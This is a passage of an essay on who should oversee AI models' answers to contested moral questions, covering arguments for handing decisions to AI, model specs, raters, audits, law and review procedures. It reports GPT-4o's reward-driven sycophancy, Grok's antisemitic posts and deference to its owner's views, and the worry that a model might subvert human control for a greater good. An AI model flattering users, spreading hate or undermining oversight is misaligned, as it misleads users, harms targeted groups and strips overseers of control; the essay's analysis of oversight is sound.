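Anthropic rejects complete obedience because a fully obedient model would be only as good as the people who control it. Others think the company has left too much room for the model's own values. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that some people prefer what he describes as OpenAI's strategy of making models follow orders. They worry that a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it had to subvert human control for the greater good. Which approach is safer depends on whether bad orders or bad values are the more likely problem.

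### The case for handing over

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. These systems should reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to become more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

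Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if people kept control and only took advice from AI, they would ignore the advice when it mattered. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong, for example, rarely stop eating it. The errors that remain are also likely to be the ones people least want to correct. A human veto would be like letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which would only make him play worse.

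The essay supports this with history, quoting Evan Williams, who doubts that any society other than our own has avoided systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and torture. Bentham's Bulldog says it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid terrible moral errors. This is a serious objection to giving humans the final word. Voters, courts and kings all had the final word on slavery at some point, and they upheld it. If the claim in case A is true, the council's vote continues a grave wrong so that people can keep eating a familiar lunch.

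However, the historical record favours machines less than it seems to, because a model trained on the writings of a slaveholding society might well have defended slavery too. People who had excluded the victims also made many of the worst decisions, so one remedy is to include more of those affected. This helped enslaved people and women, but hens can't vote, so the objection to giving humans the final word still largely holds in their case.

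Unlike some bad decisions, a lost game of chess does no lasting damage. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 950 are good. Human reviewers veto half of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, so they stop 25 bad decisions and block 95 good ones. The veto is still worth having if letting a bad decision through does more than 3.8 times as much damage as blocking a good one. That is quite possible for decisions that nobody can reverse, but unlikely for trivial ones, such as what colour the canteen chairs should be.

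Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend handing decisions to today's models. The essay first requires strong evidence that the systems aren't secretly pursuing other aims. They must also have philosophical skill, stable preferences, openness to changing their values, and enough intelligence for the task, and must have succeeded in lower-stakes work such as running a company. The essay therefore accepts the premise about unverified values, and disagrees with Anthropic mostly about how far the handover should eventually go.

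The disagreement is also about whether people lose anything by giving up control of good decisions. Bentham's Bulldog compares handing control to AI systems with electing representatives, and suggests that democratic participation may be valuable only for its results. But voters can remove their representatives. The essay says that an early handover should ideally be reversible through some legal process, which would leave people with a kind of final word. It also suggests letting people keep control of the solar system while AI systems direct the use of resources farther away. To prevent one company from seizing power, governments could require leading systems from different companies to agree on a plan. However, systems trained in similar ways tend to share mistakes, which weakens this protection.

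### Believing what one is told about right and wrong

A council could have the final word and still rely entirely on an AI model's output. Deference means believing something because of its source rather than the reasons given for it. People seem willing to defer to AI on moral questions, and many philosophers think deferring on moral questions is worse than deferring on physics.

Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, contrasts being told that it is raining with being told that a war is unjust. Most people would take a reliable person's word about the rain but would expect to think about the war for themselves. The puzzle is about "pure" moral deference. If a vet who has seen a farm's sheds says that the farm is cruel, a listener who believes her may be relying only on her knowledge of the facts, which would not be pure deference.

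According to Fileva, the philosopher Alison Hills holds that responsible people should understand why their moral beliefs are true. A councillor who relies only on the model's answer for her belief that the chicken is wrong may be right, but she won't know whether the same reasons apply to eggs or to hens from a small farm. Fileva replies that people often trust their own moral intuitions without being able to explain them, and few think this improper. A lack of understanding therefore can't be the whole problem with relying on the model.

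Fileva's own explanation is that many societies treat morality as a shared task in which every adult is expected to use their own judgement. Someone who says a conclusion feels wrong may have noticed something everyone else missed. Physics is different, because asking the whole population about quarks wouldn't improve the answer. Fileva acknowledges that some religious and traditional communities rely more on moral authorities, but warns that an authority may be selfish or not wise enough. The danger is greater with AI, because a million people repeating one model's verdict add almost nothing to it.

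Others see no difference in principle between relying on people for moral views and relying on them for other knowledge. Fileva reports that Paulina Sliwa, as well as Daniel Groll and Jason Decker, compare someone who needs to be told that burning cats for fun is wrong with someone who needs to be told that 2 + 2 = 4. They think both people lack knowledge they ought to have, but that relying on a better judge for harder questions needn't reveal such a defect. Fileva answers that a diner may let a friend work out the tip just to save effort, but shouldn't let the friend work out her moral views for that reason.

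She does allow exceptions. David Enoch argues that when the stakes are high, getting the answer right can matter more than reaching it oneself. That seems correct if we know who the better judge is. But on moral questions it is still hard to identify the expert, so the council has good reason to ask for the model's arguments and examine them.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Someone who trusts a system can let its verdict replace her own reasons, which philosophers call preemption, or she can weigh the verdict along with those reasons.

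Replacing human judgment with an AI system's looks attractive when the system is much more reliable. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions about poultry disease, a farmer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the farmer wrong in 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% of cases, while the farmer is right and the system wrong in 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5%. So the system is right in 89% of their disagreements, and a farmer who often overruled it would do worse than one who deferred to it.

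But a farmer who weighed the evidence properly would reach the same conclusion in most of these cases. The two policies differ when she has unusually good evidence of her own. If the system reports that a flock is healthy while she is looking at 50 dead birds, she should trust what she sees. Under replacement she would disregard the dead birds, which may be the only sign that an opaque system has failed. Weighing also keeps her in practice, but it takes more time and skill, and people who overrate their own judgement will do it badly.

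The case for weighing the model's conclusions, rather than adopting them automatically, is stronger in ethics, where nobody can put a figure such as 95% on the model's reliability. Weighing them also keeps the decision with the councillors. If the council's policy is to adopt whatever the model concludes, its conclusions determine the outcome even though the councillors still cast the votes.

### Which humans

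"Human judgement" could mean the judgement of several people, who may disagree about case A. A user may want to go on eating chicken. A rater who also eats chicken may give a low score to any answer that criticises her for it. The company may tell its model not to volunteer such opinions. The electorate may vote to ban cages, and a court may find that the ban violates farmers' rights.

They also have authority over different things. The user decides what she eats. The rater has no say in that, but her scores help determine what millions of other users will read, and nobody elected her. The company controls the model. The constitution gives the final say on Claude's safety to Anthropic's official decision-making processes, which are subject to outside influences such as government regulation. No individual employee has that power, and Anthropic lists a seizure of power by its own staff among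 the catastrophes it wants to avoid.

It is reasonable for a company to control its model so that it can stop the model if it is dangerous, but that control doesn't entitle the company to settle a society's moral disputes. An electorate has a better claim to decide about cages, because its members have to live under the law and can change it. But a majority that believed the doctrine in case B might vote to deprive a minority of its rights, and a court should then be able to stop it. A decision isn't legitimate just because a human made it. How review bodies and laws should divide these powers is a separate problem.

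### What the vote settles

The council's vote on the chicken settles what the canteens will serve, but not whether it is a serious wrong to cause severe suffering for a benefit one could easily do without, which is the moral premise of case A. Similarly, a jury's acquittal obliges the police to let the defendant go, but it doesn't make him innocent, and his neighbours may go on thinking he did it. Estlund thinks that a democratic decision can bind people without giving them much reason to believe it is correct, and that they may form their own opinions about justice from whatever sources they think best.

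The council can therefore require the model to stop raising the subject in canteen menus, because the council decides what menus are for. But it has no similar reason to require the model to call the chicken morally acceptable when a councillor asks. The councillors who lost the vote can keep arguing, and so can the farmer if the next vote goes against him.

If the council had the model adjusted to agree with each vote, it would be using its decision-making power to change the evidence. Next year's councillors might ask the same question, get a confident defence of the chicken, and mistake it for independent support, when the model had only been adjusted to agree with last year's vote.

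## How the oversight can be arranged, and how it fails

People can change or overrule a model's contested outputs at several points. The company writes rules for the default answers, raters score examples, members of the public comment on the rules, users change their settings, and outside auditors test the finished model. Someone who objects to an answer has a much better chance of changing it at some of these points than at others.

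### The company's published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, much as Anthropic's constitution does for Claude. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI generally wants a model to describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it wants the model to state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights, such as genocide or slavery, are wrong. The company admits that its models may therefore stay neutral about things that some people find morally wrong or offensive.

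One of OpenAI's worked examples resembles case A, in which a model tells users that buying factory-farmed meat is a serious wrong. A user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI rejects an answer that recommends adoption on ethical grounds, because the moralistic tone might alienate people who have valid reasons for choosing a breeder. But OpenAI doesn't want models to put avoiding offence above everything else. If a user demands a one-word answer on whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, the model should answer "Yes".

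OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that users and developers can override the default rules but not the hard rules, which mostly concern catastrophes, physical harm and illegality. Neutrality on moral questions is a default, so they can override it, but only by explicitly asking for something else. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the rules, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Their evidence includes public complaints and problems found in testing. Users can send feedback, but OpenAI describes no outside body that could overturn its decision.

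Publishing an AI's rules helps people tell whether an answer that offends them is a mistake or a policy. A livestock farmer who gets an unrequested lecture about chicken can point to the rule against it. A vegan who thinks that rule is wrong is in a weaker position, because she has to persuade the company that wrote it.

A lot also depends on which questions OpenAI treats as contested, like euthanasia, and which it treats as settled, like slavery. It tells models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. A company with the same policy in 1750 might well have treated slavery as a question with several reasonable sides. OpenAI says that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", but a balanced answer can also endorse the status quo, though more mildly.

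### Raters and the public

A company can choose raters because they are likely to disagree, as Google did for the DICES dataset. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues let a developer specify the make-up of a jury and trained a model to predict how each juror would label a comment. The developer has to state whose judgement counts, which an ordinary majority vote leaves hidden. The choice matters most for small groups. Suppose the ethnic group that case B describes as deserving less moral concern makes up 5% of the population. A random jury of 12 will include none of its members 54% of the time (0.95<sup>12</sup>), so the developer should reserve seats for them. A juror who is outvoted cannot appeal, but the developer can keep a record of her dissent.

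Keeping track of viewpoints can also help in training. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a small model on political answers that another model had written from four slanted viewpoints. When they labelled each answer with its viewpoint and then asked the trained model for unbiased answers, it treated opposing requests evenly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. But the original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the damage.

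Companies have also asked the public about the rules themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which they invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Only about half of the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's version.

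OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts on subjects where people's values differ. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so the average probably overstates how far people agree with OpenAI about contested outputs. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's than the Model Spec's text alone would have.

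OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside after an internal review. One reason it gave was that participants had judged individual answers without considering wider risks, such as mass political persuasion. That is a fair point, but it means that the company made the decision and treated the public's views as evidence. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, so they couldn't object if it had misread them.

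### User settings and outside audits

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that no single default can suit them all. Settings let each user choose how the model behaves. A user can ask it to argue like a vegan, or never to mention animal welfare, without giving evidence or getting permission, and can change the setting back later. This works well for disputes about tone but poorly for disputes about other people's claims, because one user's preference doesn't justify a model demeaning an ethnic group.

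Settings can also slant an answer without the reader knowing. OpenAI allows a developer to instruct a model to oppose affirmative action whenever a user asks what it believes, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI promises never to use standing instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

Outside auditors can check whether models follow the published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with other models as graders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but did worse on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Such an auditor chooses the tests and publishes the results, but can't order a company to change anything. The audit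 also takes each company's rules as the standard, so a company with bad rules could get a perfect score by following them.

### When approval counted for too much

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

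The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen suddenly. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 and the flattering one gets 0.58. If the ratings make up half, the honest answer gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training now favours flattery. The flattering answer moves ahead when the ratings pass about 43% of the total. A company could therefore double the ratings' share from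 20% to 40% and the honest answer would still score higher.

OpenAI had a chance to stop the update before its release. The automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. The company chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

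By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed its standing instructions to the model to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release "the wrong call". It promised to test for flattery, to announce even small updates, and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

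Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules, the Model Spec, had an entire section on how models shouldn't be sycophantic, meaning flattering or too ready to agree. A user who complained about flattery could have cited that section, but it hadn't prevented the training from producing sycophantic behaviour.

### When offence counted for nothing

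Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed the public instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By the morning of 8 July, users were accusing Grok of a new tilt to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). That day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of these posts were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

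xAI blamed a separate change. In its account, a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally added a set of obsolete instructions. The fuller copy of its statement on the web page *Groks instructies* lists them. They called Grok "maximally based", which is internet slang for holding opinions without caring who disapproves, and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. After experiments with the wording, xAI identified three instructions as the main culprits:

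- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Its replies should reflect the tone, context and language of the post.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

xAI said that these lines had led Grok to ignore its core values for the sake of an engaging reply. They had also made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. The company disabled Grok on X at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, after 16 hours. It deleted the obsolete instructions, tested the system again on simulations of the posts that had set it off, added monitoring and pre-release checks, and undertook to publish the new instructions. Its statement gives no figures from the experiments, so outsiders can't tell how far the change of 4 July had also contributed.

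The repair was incomplete, because xAI removed the permission for politically incorrect statements from Grok 3, but its instructions for the successor, Grok 4, still allowed them if they were well supported, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports. Grok 4 also looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering contentious questions. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what the company or Musk had said. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found that xAI had added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

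Instructions can quickly change an AI's political answers, though not all of them. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports on tests by the newspaper, which found that updates up to 11 July had moved Grok to the right on more than half of the questions. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

The two companies made opposite mistakes about people's reactions. OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence that an answer was good. xAI's obsolete instructions told Grok to disregard offence, and specifically offence taken by people with certain politics. An instruction to ignore offence removes a restraint on true and false claims alike, without making the model check which are true, so it would make case B more likely as well as case A.

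The contrast is only partial, because two of the three lines were instructions for Grok to match or engage the people it was replying to. Musk said that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Grok could therefore echo an extremist and disregard the people the extremist was attacking. Both companies would have done better to treat a reaction as a reason to examine the answer, and to assign someone to examine it before release.

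### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

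The high-risk category includes certain products, such as many medical devices, and a list of uses in fields such as hiring, education, credit, policing and the courts. The list doesn't include a general chatbot giving its opinion on chicken, but Article 14 would apply if an employer used the model in case B to rank job applicants. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. Even then, Article 14 will require only that somebody can overrule the system, and won't specify which moral view the system or its overseer should take.

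The United States has gone further in regulating the content of answers, though only for models that the federal government buys. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, told them to write these principles into contracts, obtain documentation from suppliers, and make sure that users can report answers that break the principles.

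Critics object that the government then defines neutrality, and the wording of the order supports them. It gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma and names concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, but it gives no example from the political right. A supplier that wants a contract therefore has reason to ask what the current administration would regard as neutral, and a later administration could name different dogmas. The requirements of truthfulness and neutrality may also conflict. An official who asks why some groups earn less may need the evidence on discrimination, regardless of which party's views it supports.

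In the order's defence, a government needs some way to choose its tools, and companies may still sell other models to everyone else. Suppliers can also meet part of the requirement by disclosing their instructions, which would be useful under any administration. But companies may find it cheaper to maintain one version for all customers, and then the government's definition would also shape the models used by people who have no contract with the government.

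### Reviewers who only approve

Laws like the AI Act rely on a person to overrule a machine when necessary. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that provide for such oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They tend to rely too much on an algorithm's advice, and when they depart from it, they often make the decision worse. Green also argues that the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty system because a person will check it, then blame that person when the system fails.

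More recent evidence supports this. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. People chose candidates from different ethnic groups at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. A human reviewer might therefore pass on the prejudice in case B without holding it herself. A single AI adviser also misled many people in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

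A company may not notice that its reviewers approve everything, because approving everything can look accurate. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 answers, of which 20 are faulty. If she approves all of them, 98% of her decisions are right. A more careful colleague catches 15 of the faulty answers but wrongly rejects 20 good ones. He makes 25 mistakes, so only 97.5% of his decisions are right, even though she catches none of the faulty answers.

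The company could instead insert answers with known faults and count how many each reviewer catches. For contested outputs, the faults might include a misquoted study or a verdict that changes when a different ethnic group is named. Reviewers also need enough time to read the answers and the authority to delay a release. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, but the company was free to release it anyway.

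Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. A private company could do much the same by publishing its reviewers' results on the inserted faults.

### Case A under review

Suppose a farmers' union complains about the model in case A, and the company reviews the answer properly. The reviewer begins with the facts. She finds good evidence of severe suffering among caged hens but weaker evidence for some cattle, and she finds that some users couldn't easily give up meat for health or financial reasons. The answer made a sweeping statement about all factory-farmed meat and nearly all users. The company should correct this whatever it decides about the moral claim.

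She then checks how the model treats opposing views by asking it for the best case against buying the meat and the best case for allowing it, and comparing their accuracy and quality. She also checks whether its verdicts on pork and eggs are consistent. Suppose the essays are equally good, but the model adds its accusation when answering three in ten requests for a chicken recipe. The accusation is out of place in a recipe, even if it is true.

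Next, the company asks 120 raters, in separate questions, whether the answer contains a mistake, whether it is fair and whether it offends them. Of the raters, 30 earn their living from livestock, 30 eat no meat and 60 do neither. In this invented example, the answer offends 24 of the livestock workers (80%), three of the people who eat no meat (10%) and 27 of the others (45%). The total is 54 raters, or 45%, but the company should record the three groups separately because their rates differ so much. The written comments may be more useful than the percentages. If a farmer points out that a welfare law has changed, the reviewer has a new fact to check.

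A named committee now decides on the default. If a user asks for a recipe, the model gives her one and no longer volunteers a moral accusation. If she asks whether buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, it plainly describes the animals' suffering, even though this may offend some people. It then explains that the answer depends on whether it is seriously wrong to cause severe suffering for a benefit one could easily do without, and gives the best arguments on each side. She can still ask it to argue for either conclusion.

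When the company publishes its decision, it should explain that it doesn't want its default answer to settle a moral question for millions of people while informed people disagree about it. It shouldn't imply that the review showed the accusation was false, because the review didn't show that. It should also admit that if the accusation is true, users will hear a milder version of something they ought to know, and the animals can't object.

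Either side can appeal to a panel that includes people from outside the company and nobody from the original committee. An appeal can succeed by identifying a factual error, unequal treatment, a misapplied rule or an argument that the committee overlooked. The number of complaints is not a ground for appeal. Both the farmers' union and an animal charity should be able to appeal, because without the charity nobody would speak for the animals. If the charity produced a very strong new argument for the moral claim, the panel would have to consider whether the default should still be neutral, and couldn't just reply that opinion is divided. The company should rerun the tests after every update, because changes that look harmless individually can be harmful together.

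### Where case B is stopped

The factual check would remove many of the false claims people make in support of case B, but not the version that appeals to ancestry alone. That version fails at the next step, because the model's verdict changes when the reviewer swaps the names of two ethnic groups. OpenAI forbids its models to treat people differently in this way when helping with decisions, and users and developers can't override the rule. In OpenAI's example, a model that gives Mike's mathematical proof five out of five must not give Maria 4.5 for the same proof.

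Under such a rule, case B never reaches the step where the company considers raters' disagreement and chooses a default. This protects the group even where most raters share the prejudice, and users cannot restore the answer through their settings. The rule takes a side, so the company should publish the rule's premise of equal concern as a moral commitment, not a technical requirement.

People should still be able to appeal over whether an answer breaks the rule. For example, OpenAI wants a model to answer a user who asks how average scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, differ by ethnicity, and to mention that many underlying factors affect the scores. If a company's filter blocked that answer for resembling case B, a teacher who had asked for the figures should win her appeal, because average test scores don't rank anybody's moral worth.
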